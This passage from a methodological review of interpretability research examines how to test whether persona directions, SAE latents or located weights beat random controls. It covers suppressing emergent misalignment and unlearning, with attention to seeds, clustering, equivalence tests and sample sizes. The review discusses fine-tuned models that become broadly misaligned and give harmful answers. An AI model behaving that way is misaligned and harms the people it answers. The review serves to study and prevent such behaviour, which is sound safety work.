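The "evil" vector had caused misalignment in every model the researchers added it to, yet projecting it out of the medical model at the vector's most effective layer left 27.3% of answers misaligned, compared with 21.0% without projection. Projecting it out at every layer reduced misalignment to 7.6%, but only 26% of answers were still coherent prose. These figures imply that about 29% of the coherent prose was misaligned, roughly the same as in the model without projection. Drake and Eberstadt do not claim that the model needs this vector.

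In the 14B model, Nadaf projected the persona subspace out of an already misaligned model during generation. This removed 36.0% of the misalignment (95% confidence interval 16.6% to 51.9%), while projecting out a random subspace increased it by 1.6%. The same projection during training had prevented misalignment completely. Nadaf concludes that the subspace is necessary for misalignment to form but carries only about a third of it afterwards. The rest may depend on other parts of the model, or projection may be less effective after training.

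Similar results exist outside emergent misalignment. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, studied why Llama-3.3-70B sometimes responds to a mildly awkward request, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise, with a clarifying question instead of the message. He found a direction by comparing activations just before the two kinds of response in 50 prompts, then projected it out at all 80 layers while the model answered 50 others. He repeated the experiment with the two sets swapped.

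| Prompts tested | No projection | Random direction removed | Chosen direction removed | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 21 of 50 | 19 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 0.83 |
| Other half | 23 of 50 | 23 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 1.00 |

The figures are counts of clarifying questions. The directions from the two halves had a cosine of 0.82, so the procedure found nearly the same direction twice. Jalal-Kamali also checked whether the random projection had any effect. It changed the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 answers, so the control was not accidentally switched off. That check is easy to pass, though, because the model always chose its most probable token, and a tiny change in the activations could change one close choice and alter everything after it.

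### Why some features pass and others fail

Much of the difference between the personal-data latents and the persona directions probably comes from the choice of metric. Almost any damage to the model lowers the log-probability of a particular phone number. A misalignment rate counts only answers that are both coherent and harmful, so damage is unlikely to raise it. Adding an arbitrary direction is therefore unlikely to increase the number of misaligned answers, though it can, as happened with random directions in the base model.

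If damaging the model improves the score, choosing latents by that score can favour ones that damage the model. Lee and colleagues kept the latent that lowered the log-probability most, which favours very active latents at layers where any large push disrupts the model. An equally large push from the control is then just as disruptive or more so. Choosing latents by steering isn't necessarily a mistake. Wang and colleagues also did it, but they looked for misaligned answers and limited how many answers could become incoherent.

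A cap on lost accuracy also limits the steering strength. Lee and colleagues set no such cap and, following earlier practice, used one strength for every latent. A cap would have ruled out the chosen latents in Qwen's layer 18 and Gemma's layer 20 before any comparison with random directions. When the researchers varied the strength in Qwen, the chosen latent beat the random direction at the two lowest settings but lost to it from the third onward. Specificity therefore depends on the strength as well as the latent, and researchers who plan to use a greater strength in training than in their tests should repeat the comparison at that strength.

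The layer matters too, but it doesn't explain the pattern by itself. Vetter and colleagues found effective latents only in the middle layers, and the one successful personal-data latent was halfway through Llama. Yet Gemma's layer 20, where all the other latents beat the chosen one, is also close to the middle.

Some of these controls are harder to beat than others. In the personal-data experiments, the random direction moved the activations as far as the real one. Projecting out an isotropic direction hardly moves the activations, so the random arms in Nadaf and Jalal-Kamali had little chance of changing the model's behaviour. A usage-matched control could be much harder to beat, as the other latents from the same SAE were for the layer 8 latent in Llama.

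A direction that passes these tests may still be the wrong one to train against. Adding the "evil" vector causes misalignment, but the vector isn't needed for the misalignment produced by training on bad medical advice. Vetter and colleagues found that the latents that most strongly induced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 didn't reliably repair misaligned models. Researchers who plan to suppress a feature during training should therefore test whether removing it helps, as Ustaomeroglu and Qu did when they required latents both to induce misalignment and to repair it. A feature may still be worth suppressing during training even if removing it afterward has a weak effect. Nadaf's subspace accounted for only about a third of the misalignment in a finished model, but projecting it out from the start of training prevented all of it.

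## Whether the tools that choose features and locations beat random choice

Before testing latents by steering, Ustaomeroglu and Qu needed an SAE to supply about 131,000 candidates and had to choose a layer for the penalty. Researchers can compare both kinds of choice with chance by giving an SAE random parts or by training randomly chosen weights. In several of these comparisons, random choice did almost as well as the tool, and sometimes better.

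Such checks are older than SAEs. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a classifier's decision. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts that the maps could still look plausible after the researchers replaced the classifier's weights with random ones. A map that hardly changes after this replacement can't be explaining what the classifier learned.

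In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks for probes. They gave each word an arbitrary label and trained a probe to predict it from a model's activations. If a probe can learn arbitrary labels, its success with real labels, such as parts of speech, may come more from the probe's own training than from what the model represents.

### SAEs with random parts

An SAE has an encoder, which determines how active each latent is, and a decoder, which contains each latent's direction. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained ordinary SAEs on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and compared them with three restricted versions:

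- With a frozen decoder, every direction keeps its random starting value, and the encoder has to make the best of them.
- With a frozen encoder, the pattern each latent responds to is random. The SAE can learn only the latent's direction and how strong the pattern must be to activate it.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can change, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

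If the usual tests measure what an SAE has learned, these versions should do badly. One test is explained variance, the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reconstructs. Another, sparse probing, measures how well the single best latent predicts a concept such as sentiment, where guessing scores 0.50. A third, causal editing, checks whether changing latents can alter one fact and leave others alone, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it gives for the city. The table shows the results for one SAE design at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

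| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A fourth test measures interpretability. A language model describes a latent from texts that activate it, then uses the description to predict which other texts will activate it. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one scored 0.88.

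In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, fully trained SAEs did significantly better than the baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing, across all the models, layers and designs. They conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, but they base this on whichever baseline did best on each test, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on all of them.

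The frozen decoder's good probing score is not very surprising, because probing uses the latents' activations, which come from the trained encoder. The test also picks the best of 73,728 latents for each concept, so some will do well by luck.

Causal editing is more relevant to steering and projection because it depends on the directions themselves. Its score averages two things, whether the intended fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. The trained SAE scored 0.22 above that baseline, and the frozen decoder only about 0.05 above it. Roughly three-quarters of the gain disappeared when the directions were random.

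On Llama-3-8B, the causal editing test could hardly distinguish good SAEs from useless ones. One frozen SAE explained none of the variance and performed at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for its fully trained counterpart. The close results on this model are therefore weak evidence that random directions are as good as learned ones.

The soft-frozen decoder matched the trained SAE on causal editing, but its directions aren't really random. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, so a latent that starts perpendicular to a concept can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. The best of 73,728 isotropic random directions would reach only about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen latent has practically no chance of matching a given concept exactly, but an exact match may not be necessary. When they allowed the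 directions to turn by only up to 18 degrees, the causal editing score was still 0.68, well above the frozen decoder's, so even a little learning seems to help considerably.

Their experiment with artificial activations is harder to dismiss. They built the activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the directions the SAEs found were among the most common. An SAE trained on ordinary text could therefore reconstruct activations well and still have no latent for a persona that rarely appears in that text.

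Korznikov and colleagues repeat the probing test with five latents per concept, because testing single latents might be unfair to SAEs if concepts are spread over groups of latents. The fully trained SAEs beat the best frozen version by 3% to 8%, which they consider too small to support this objection. They also point out that researchers label and steer latents one at a time, and a dictionary that worked only in groups would not support that practice. They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs.

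### SAEs trained on random networks

Another control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of these models with random weights. A language model then described 100 latents from each SAE and tried to predict where they would be active.

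The descriptions worked about as well for the random models as for the trained ones, especially at the larger sizes. They failed only in another control, where a word's embedding was new random noise each time the word appeared.

This happens because a random network still processes the same word in a similar way each time, so an SAE can learn a latent for "papers" or "trainers", which is easy to describe and predict. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activate each latent. In the random models, latents mostly responded to one token or a few. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. For example, one latent in the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model responded to language about economic development.

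Other comparisons have favoured trained models and learned features. Heap and colleagues cite work in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained chess-playing models than in random ones, and other work in which description scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), learned features also got better description scores than the baselines. So description scores can detect learning in some settings, but a high score alone doesn't show that a latent reflects anything the model learned.

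*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows that the problem extends beyond SAEs. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent responses using a standard analysis. The paper trains probes on the activations of BERT, an older language model, to detect whether film reviews are positive, and repeats this with 100 randomised copies of the model. Probes on the trained model beat guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better than probes on the randomised copies at any layer.

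BERT's activations may still contain information about sentiment, since much of what a probe uses can come from the words themselves and survive random layers. In the paper's experiment on parts of speech, the middle layers did beat the random copies, and in a small Pythia model the last layers represented the locations of places better than random layers did. A randomised network is therefore a good control for testing whether training created some structure, but it can't show whether the model uses that structure, which is what matters for an intervention.

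### Why a weak dictionary can still contain a useful direction

An SAE can fail all of these checks and still be useful for a training intervention. The interpretability scores are averages over 100 or 200 randomly chosen latents, whereas Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised only 20 out of about 131,000. If an SAE had 20 excellent latents and the rest were worthless, the excellent ones would barely change its average score. The probing and editing tests also use concepts such as professions and capital cities, so they provide little evidence of how well an SAE represents a bad persona.

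Steering a model along a direction tests that direction's effect, regardless of where the direction came from. Vetter and colleagues found that latents chosen for their descriptions caused far more misalignment than random latents from the same lists. This result would hold even if most of the SAE's other latents were meaningless. Directions from an SAE can also fail the test. Most of the SAE latents for personal data described in the previous section did not do clearly better than random directions.

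The checks do weaken two other claims. A convincing description is not enough to show that a latent represents what its name suggests. And success with a few latents doesn't show that training the SAE was worthwhile, because a partly random SAE might have supplied equally good ones. Researchers could test this by running the whole selection procedure on a frozen and a soft-frozen SAE and training against the latents it picks. None of the training experiments described so far did this. The frozen decoder would probably do badly, since even its best direction would be almost perpendicular to the persona, but the soft-frozen one might do well.

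### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Researchers also have to decide where in the model to intervene. Most tests of this choice concern facts rather than personas, partly because it is easy to check whether a model still answers a factual question correctly.

Causal tracing is a common way to locate a fact in a model. Researchers garble the subject of a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", then restore the original activations in one place at a time. If restoring them at some layer brings back "Paris", that layer seems to be important for recalling the fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues found that the tracing results gave no useful guidance about which layer to edit to change the fact. Edits at other layers could work just as well or better.

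Many earlier studies had tested a location by editing it and checking that the model's behaviour changed. Hase and colleagues point out that this can't show whether the location was necessary or the best choice. Nobody had tried the same edit elsewhere as a control.

A fact's location need not matter for changing a model's answer. Suppose layer 5 adds 1 to the score for "Paris". Training can reduce that contribution to 0, or it can make layer 9 subtract 1. The answer changes in the same way, but in the second case layer 5 still stores the fact.

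### Training located weights and random ones

Unlearning, or training a model to forget selected data, allows a direct comparison with random choice. Many unlearning methods first identify the weights that seem to store the data, then train only those, hoping to leave other knowledge intact. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested three such methods on 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors, a tenth of which the models had to forget. Each method selected 10% of the value vectors, which are parts of the weights thought to store facts. As a control, the researchers trained a random 10% instead.

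The table shows how well each choice balanced forgetting against keeping other knowledge, measured over the whole course of unlearning. Higher scores are better.

| How the weights were chosen | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| At random (average of three draws) | 0.529 | 0.582 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 |
| Activations | 0.522 | 0.542 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 |

Random choice scored highest in both models. In Llama, its lead over WAGLE was smaller than the variation between random draws, but in OLMo its lead over every method was much larger than this variation.

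These methods may have picked the wrong weights. To rule this out, Lee, Hwang and colleagues trained a model so that they knew which weights stored the data to be forgotten. They first trained it on everything except that data. They then taught it the data while updating only a random 10% of the value vectors, so whatever it learned had to be stored there. Finally, they made it forget the data by training either those same vectors or a different random 10%.

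Knowing the true location made no clear difference. Across 16 comparisons (four unlearning methods, two models and two measures), the true location scored better in nine and the random one in seven, and no difference was close to significant (the smallest p-value was 0.31). With five runs per arm, a small advantage could have gone undetected. The facts were also stored artificially, and ordinary training may store them differently.

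Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) report a similar result with a different design in *Storage Is Not Strategy*. They taught Qwen2.5-7B invented facts, either through a LoRA or through the model's own weights, and developed a score that identified where a fact was stored with an AUROC of 0.98 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But the storage location was the better place to remove the fact for only 17 of 36 facts.

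Training the LoRA worked better for 35 of the 36 facts, wherever they were stored, which could explain why that figure is close to chance. If half of the facts were in the LoRA, as the paper's paired design suggests, where a fact was stored would match the better place to train about half the time. The experiment shows that one place can be better for removing nearly every fact, but it provides less evidence about how to choose among places that are equally easy to train.

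In a larger comparison, Qian and colleagues tested ten ways of selecting which weights to update during unlearning, including random selection, in models trained on facts about fictitious authors. They reported how far each fell short of their own method, which selects weights by estimating how much updating them would help forgetting and how much it would damage other knowledge. Random selection came third of the ten under both unlearning objectives, ahead of WAGLE, MemFlex and five others. Their method beat random selection by only 0.005 under one objective and 0.007 under the other, but beat WAGLE by 0.14 and 0.30. The scores for their method came from separate runs, so such small leads may not be real.

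A locating method can also be reliable without being useful. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) reruns its method with different random seeds and finds that more than three-quarters of the selected parts come from the same layers each time. The choices are therefore not arbitrary, but only a comparison with random parts could show that they are good. Locations may also become outdated as training changes the model. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) examines this problem and finds that gradient-based methods are better at predicting which parts will matter later.

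### Location may matter more for lasting removal

Locating methods look better when researchers test whether the removed knowledge can be recovered. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) stored invented personal data, such as phone numbers and email addresses, in known weights of models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They divided the invented people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights. Existing unlearning methods stopped the models from giving out the data but mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks often recovered the data. A simple method that trained only the weights that held the data removed it more thoroughly and resisted these attacks better.

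This fits the example of the two layers. If layer 9 has learned to cancel layer 5's contribution, the model stops outputting "Paris", but a different prompt or a little more training may undo the cancellation. Removing layer 5's contribution instead leaves nothing to recover. Lee, Hwang and colleagues measured how much the models forgot and retained, and the two solutions can score the same on such measures.

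*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2025) also argues that location affects how long unlearning lasts. The paper distinguishes the early part of the model that looks up a fact from the later parts that turn it into an answer. Causal tracing and similar methods tend to find components that strongly affect the output. According to the paper, editing those could leave the fact in the model, where another prompt might extract it. Training the lookup components instead made the unlearning hold up better when the researchers changed the question format or tried to reteach the facts.

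Attributing these benefits to location requires a control arm that trains the same number of weights elsewhere and is tested against the same attacks. Otherwise, the difference might come from training few weights, which could itself make unlearning more or less durable regardless of where those weights are.

The same comparison would be useful for persona interventions, where researchers usually choose layers from experience or by testing a finished model. They could repeat the intervention at random layers, computing a new persona direction for each, and then continue training without the intervention. If misalignment stayed low only with the layers researchers had selected, their selection would have been worthwhile, even if the random layers had looked equally good at first.

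## How many random directions and training runs a comparison needs

A comparison with random choice depends partly on luck. If researchers drew another random direction or trained the models again, the rates would change, and the arm that did better might no longer do so. Chance enters through

- the answers sampled from each model,
- the questions researchers ask,
- the training seed, which can set the order of the examples and the starting values of a LoRA,
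- the random direction in the control arm, and
- the choice of target direction or feature.

Repeating one of these doesn't average out the others. Ten thousand answers to eight questions give a precise rate for one trained model on those questions, but they don't show what the next training run would produce. The judge also adds a little noise. When Drake and Eberstadt had the same 800 answers scored twice, the judge flagged 38 the first time and 41 the second.

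### What 800 answers per arm can show

In their first run, 13 of 800 answers were misaligned after persona deletion and 35 of 800 after random deletion, or 1.6% against 4.4%. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.016 × 0.984/800 + 0.044 × 0.956/800) ≈ 0.0085

or 0.85 percentage points. The difference of 2.75 points is 3.2 times as large, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.1 to 4.4 points. If the two models really had the same rate, a gap this large in favour of persona deletion would occur about once in a thousand comparisons. Sampling noise in the answers therefore doesn't explain it.

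But this calculation ignores variation between training runs. The misalignment rates of the five untreated models that differed only in their seed had a standard deviation of 2.2 points. The difference between two such models would have a standard deviation of about 3 points, which is more than the gap between the two deletion arms. One pair of models could therefore give a p-value of 0.001 even if the deleted direction made no difference.

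Sampling more answers would hardly help, because answer sampling accounts for only about a tenth of the variance between those five runs. An unlimited number of answers from one run would reduce the variance of the estimated rate from 5.0 to 4.5 squared percentage points, while spreading the same 800 answers over two training runs would reduce it to 2.7. Five runs give only a rough estimate, and the one run that barely became misaligned contributes most of the spread, but adding runs would clearly reduce the variance more than adding answers.

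Using the same seeds in both arms also reduces the noise in the difference between them. In Drake and Eberstadt's medical experiment at 32B, misalignment was highest with seed 0 and lowest with seed 2 in all three arms. The difference between steering away from the persona and steering along a random vector therefore had a standard deviation of only 2.5 points across seeds, when it would have been about 6 if the arms had varied independently.

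In the deletion experiment, the three matched seeds give differences of 2.75, 3.75 and 4.88 points. Treating these differences as the sample gives an average of 3.8 points, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 6.4. This is weaker evidence than the pooled answers seem to provide, but it applies to new training runs.

The seed can also affect the target direction if researchers extract it from a fine-tuned model. Drake and Eberstadt computed the insecure-code direction from each of several training runs and found cosines of 0.75 to 0.84 between these directions. The overlap between the insecure-code direction and the direction from bad medical advice ranged from 0.18 to 0.30, depending on the run. Resampling the answers from a single run gave an interval for this overlap only a few thousandths wide, so they decided not to report that interval.

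### Answers to the same question are not independent

Some questions draw out much more misalignment than others, so a hundred answers to one question give less information than one answer to each of a hundred questions. Clustered standard errors account for this by treating each question, rather than each answer, as the unit. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that clustering can more than triple the standard error, according to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such analyses.

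Clustering by prompt has an effect of similar size in the persona experiments. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports an untreated rate of 27.7%, based on 2,100 answers to 83 prompts. The 95% interval, clustered by prompt, runs from 21.3% to 34.6%. If the answers were independent, it would run from about 25.8% to 29.6%. The 2,100 answers are therefore about as informative as 175 independent ones.

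Drake and Eberstadt also clustered by question when they compared LoRA training on insecure and secure code. The difference was 3.3 points, with an interval from 0.8 to 6.3. If they had treated all 3,200 answers per arm as independent, the interval would have been less than a quarter as wide.

Whether clustering is necessary depends on the claim. A researcher who cares only about the eight standard questions can ignore it, because another experiment would use the same eight. But a researcher making a claim about misalignment in general is using those questions as a small sample of all the questions one could ask. The 2.75-point difference is then less certain than it looks. If its standard error tripled, the difference would barely exceed it.

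It probably wouldn't triple, because both arms answered the same questions, so some of the variation between questions cancels out. In Nadaf's results, the untreated rate alone is uncertain by about a quarter of its value in either direction, but the ratio of the random arm's rate to the untreated rate is 0.993, with an interval from 0.924 to 1.070. Researchers should compare the arms question by question, and collect extra answers from new questions rather than more samples from the old ones.

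### The number of random draws limits the p-value

Suppose the target direction is no better than a random one. The target and m random directions then form a group of m + 1 in which each is equally likely to have the largest effect, so the target comes first with probability 1/(m + 1). If b of the random directions do at least as well as the target, the p-value is

p = (b + 1)/(m + 1)

which is never smaller than 1/(m + 1). With one random direction, the lowest possible p-value is 0.5. With three it is 0.25. Researchers need 19 random directions to reach 0.05 and 99 to reach 0.01, however many answers they sample from each model.

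Permutation tests, which shuffle the labels on existing measurements, have a similar limit. Nadaf points out that a p-value of 0.0001 in his results is the lowest that 10,000 permutations can produce. But shuffling labels takes almost no compute, whereas each new direction in a training experiment requires another run.

Researchers also need at least two draws to estimate how much random directions differ from one another. If they are willing to assume a normal distribution, they can then get p-values below the limit set by ranking. For a one-sided p-value of 0.05, the target must lie 7.7 standard deviations from the average of two draws, 3.4 from the average of three, or 1.9 from the average of ten. So three draws may be enough for a very large effect, if the normal assumption is roughly right.

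Running more seeds doesn't replace testing more random directions. Suppose researchers train with five seeds, use a new random direction each time, and find that the target direction wins every time. These wins aren't independent, because all five comparisons use the same target. If it happens to be unusually helpful for reasons unrelated to its concept, it will keep winning. A p-value of 1/32, or about 0.03, the chance of five heads in a row, would therefore be too low. Even if seeds made no difference, an arbitrary direction would beat five others with probability 1/6. To account for chance in both seeds and directions, researchers could compare one target run with 19 random runs, each with its own seed and direction.

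The choice of draw also matters more for some types of control than for others. Low-rank isotropic projections all remove nearly the same tiny share of the activations, so a second one will probably behave like the first. Steering vectors and SAE latents can differ much more from draw to draw.

### Choosing the best candidate

The ranking formula assumes that researchers fixed the target before seeing its results. Often they have tried many candidates and kept the best. Suppose K candidates have no special effect and their scores follow a standard normal distribution. The probability that the best score is below x is Φ(x)ᴷ, where Φ(x) is the share of the distribution below x. For K = 50, the median and mean of the best score are both about 2.2.

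The best of 50 useless candidates therefore scores about 2.2 standard deviations above a typical random direction. It would beat one new random direction with probability 50/51, or 98%. It would beat all 19 directions in the test above with probability 50/69, or 72%, although only 5% of useless targets are supposed to pass that test.

A useless candidate can rank first because it was lucky on the selection data or because it disturbs the model more than the others do. Testing it on new data removes only the first advantage. To remove both, researchers also need to apply the same selection to the control, by drawing K random candidates, keeping the best one on the selection data, and testing it on the new data. With K = 50, nineteen such controls require 950 random candidates, which is feasible in a finished model but hardly in training.

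In the study of memorised personal data, Lee and colleagues selected each latent on some patients and tested it on others, so luck in the selection couldn't carry over to the test results. They did no such selection among the random directions, which gave the chosen latents an advantage. Most of those latents still failed to clearly beat the random directions, and the advantage makes that failure more informative.

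The one successful latent beat all 20 other latents from its SAE, which gives a p-value of 1/21, or 0.048. That rank would be weak evidence by itself, since the latent was the only case out of 36 to pass the earlier tests. Its lead was more than a hundred times the average effect of the others, which is much better evidence.

Comparing averages avoids the problem of selecting the best-performing direction after seeing the results. Vetter and colleagues compared all their chosen persona latents with all the random ones, and they chose the latents before measuring the effects of steering. A permutation test that shuffled the labels "chosen" and "random" within each model gave p < 0.001 for a difference of 3.27 points in misalignment.

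In Gemma 2, the 50 random latents produced 0.06% misalignment on average, so the best of them could have produced at most about 3%, and only if the other 49 produced none. The best chosen latent reached 35%, so its advantage can't be explained by comparing a maximum with an average.

Testing several targets creates a similar problem. Drake and Eberstadt compared directions built from three datasets of bad advice with random directions and obtained p-values of 0.017, 0.038 and 0.074. Two of these are below 0.05, but none passed the threshold of about 0.008 that Drake and Eberstadt had set in advance by dividing 0.05 by six. A ranking test would need at least 119 random directions to reach that threshold.

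The dead salmon appeared to have brain responses because the analysis omitted this kind of correction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the error by testing many components of a randomised language model's activations for correlation with the sentiment of film reviews. Without a correction, some of the correlations appear significant.

### What the published comparisons used

The last column of the table gives the lowest p-value that ranking one target among its random controls could produce.

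| Comparison | Random controls | Training seeds | Lowest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadaf, projection during training | 1 subspace | 3 | 0.50 |
| Drake and Eberstadt, deletion during training (32B) | 1 direction per run, not stated whether new for each seed | 3 | 0.25 or 0.50 |
| Drake and Eberstadt, steering during training (7B) | 1 new vector per seed | 3 | 0.25 |
| Lee and colleagues, suppression in finished models | 3 isotropic directions; also 20 other latents in 4 of 36 cases | 1 | 0.25; 0.048 |
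| Henry, projection in pretrained models | 10 directions for each of 472 combinations of concept and model | – | 0.09 |
| Vetter and colleagues, steering in finished models | 50 latents per model | 1 | 0.02 |

None of the training experiments could reach the 0.05 significance level by ranking. Their conclusions depend on the size of the effects and on the expectation that other random directions would behave like the ones they used. That expectation is reasonable for Nadaf's isotropic projection, where the random arm's results were almost identical to the untreated arm's. It is less reasonable for steering during training, where random vectors had a sizeable effect that varied between runs.

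Henry's study drew ten random directions per combination, which is too few to judge any single combination, but the concept direction beat all ten in each of the 472 combinations. These 472 results are not independent, because they come from only 29 models, and this dependence can greatly change a p-value. Henry also compared two ways of choosing the layer for a concept direction, and one won in 341 of 493 combinations. Treating those combinations as independent coin flips would give a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁷, but Henry treated the 29 models as the sample and obtained 0.0013.

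### Testing a claim of no effect

Researchers often want to show that the random arm had no effect. A non-significant difference doesn't establish this, because a small or noisy experiment will usually produce one even when there is an effect. An equivalence test instead presumes a difference large enough to matter unless the data show otherwise. Researchers decide in advance how large that difference would be, then check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within that margin. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin.

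Random deletion lowered the misalignment rate by 0.17 points when pooled over Drake and Eberstadt's three seeds, with a 90% interval from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 0.9. Treating the three seeds as the sample gives nearly the same interval. Random deletion would therefore count as equivalent to no deletion with a margin of 1.5 points, but not 1 point. A real placebo effect of 1.2 points remains possible, and it would be about 30% of the reduction from deleting the persona direction.

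Nadaf's random projection meets a stricter standard, because the interval for the ratio of its rate to the untreated rate lies within 10% of 1. But that interval reflects variation between prompts, so it supports equivalence only for the one subspace he drew.

In another of his experiments, an equivalence test failed. He removed a supposedly harmful component from a misaligned model and tested whether this reduced misalignment more than it reduced the model's ability to portray a bad character. The difference was not significant, but when he clustered by prompt, the interval extended beyond the margin he had set in advance. He therefore reports that he found no significant difference, but does not claim that the two reductions are equivalent.

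Equivalence tests need a lot of data. If 5% of answers are misaligned in both arms, a test needs about 8,100 independent answers per arm to have an 80% chance of showing that the rates differ by less than 1 percentage point. Clustering and differences between training runs raise that number.

### Screening random directions before training

Twenty training runs of a 32-billion-parameter model may be too expensive. A cheaper design tests most of the random directions on a finished model:

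1. Draw perhaps 200 random directions that match the target's usage or the disturbance it causes.
2. Apply each to a finished misaligned model, and record the misalignment rate and the share of coherent answers. Rank the target among them.
3. Choose three of the directions at random, and separately the three that reduced misalignment most without garbling the text.
4. For each of three seeds, train one model with the target, one with a randomly chosen direction, and one with a top-ranked direction. Test all nine on questions that played no part in the screening.

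The randomly chosen directions estimate the ordinary placebo effect, and the top-ranked ones provide a harder test. The screening can give the target a p-value as low as 1/201, but only for its effect on the finished model. Ranking the target against three randomly chosen directions by their training results can't give a p-value below 0.25, so researchers should report the size of the gap between the target and those directions, along with the results for each direction.

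Screening can also favour the wrong directions, because effects on a finished model don't reliably predict effects during training. Nadaf's projection worked far better during training than on a finished model. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiments, adding a persona direction to finished models caused misalignment, but adding it during training did not.

A more basic limitation is that screening involves no training. A random direction may have no visible effect on a finished model but still act as a regulariser during training, slow learning or let the weights adapt to a constant push. These are some of the placebo effects that matter most in training. Screening can therefore help researchers choose demanding controls, but it can't show that the rejected directions would have been harmless placebos.

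Measuring how the loss on the training data changes along each direction would bring the screening closer to training. This takes only forward passes, and could identify random directions that help the model fit the data about as much as the target does. Drake and Eberstadt found some evidence that these slopes are informative. Across four datasets, a steeper slope along the persona direction went with more misalignment, and the chance of four items falling into the right order at random is 1 in 24. However, they measured the slopes in models they had already trained, so the result doesn't show that slopes measured before training would identify the right controls.

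## What evidence supports the claim that a mechanism is being used

With enough draws and seeds, researchers can establish that deleting one direction prevents more misalignment than deleting others. Papers often go further and claim that the direction is a bad persona, or that training on bad data causes misalignment by activating this persona. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
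|---|---|
| The procedure helps | Less misalignment than with no intervention, at the same level of narrow skill |
| This direction matters | Less misalignment than with matched substitutes |
| The direction stands for the named concept | A different result from directions for neighbouring concepts, found in the same way |
| Ordinary training uses the direction to produce the behaviour | Movement along the direction in untreated runs, and less of the behaviour when researchers block or undo that movement |

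If a persona direction beats a random direction, that shows only that the persona direction matters. A random direction has no particular meaning, so the persona direction could beat it whether it represents villainy, fiction in general, or a reckless tone. The comparison also uses altered training runs, which may develop differently from ordinary ones.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes similar distinctions for refusal. If a classifier can predict from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse, that layer contains information about refusal. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, those activations affect refusal under the tested conditions. Neither result shows that researchers have found the refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will work against a new type of jailbreak.

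### Directions for neighbouring concepts

A steering vector can work for reasons other than the concept it is named after. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, built one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and one for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. Each vector was the difference between a model's activations after an instruction to apply the framework and after a neutral instruction. They steered three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on moral dilemmas, and a judge scored from 0 to 1 how well each answer applied each framework.

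Let K(v) be the average Kantian score when steering with vector v, and U(v) the average utilitarian score. With v_K and v_U for the two vectors, their measure of specificity is

½ [K(v_K) − K(v_U)] + ½ [U(v_U) − U(v_K)]

Effects that are the same for both vectors cancel out. If both raise the Kantian score by 0.3 and the utilitarian score by 0.2, the specificity is zero, although each vector would look successful compared with a random one.

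In all 18 main configurations, specificity was below 1/12, the minimum useful value Xu and Sun had set in advance. Asking for a framework in the prompt worked far better, moving the two scores apart by 0.75 to 1 point.

The two vectors were similar. If we write them as s + d and s − d, where s is the part they share, d accounted for only 5% to 8% of their squared length, which corresponds to a cosine of roughly 0.84 to 0.90. The shared part resembled the effect of asking the model to apply some unnamed ethical framework.

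The vectors were weak, so this isn't a clean example of vectors that beat random ones without being specific. On held-out dilemmas, none met the researchers' criteria for a useful effect on its own framework. But stronger steering didn't separate the frameworks much either, even though the same procedure produced distinct vectors for optimistic and pessimistic tones.

For a misalignment persona, a comparable control would be the direction for another character, such as a rude but harmless one. If deleting the rude character's direction during training prevented just as much misalignment, the misalignment persona's direction might represent playing a character rather than being bad.

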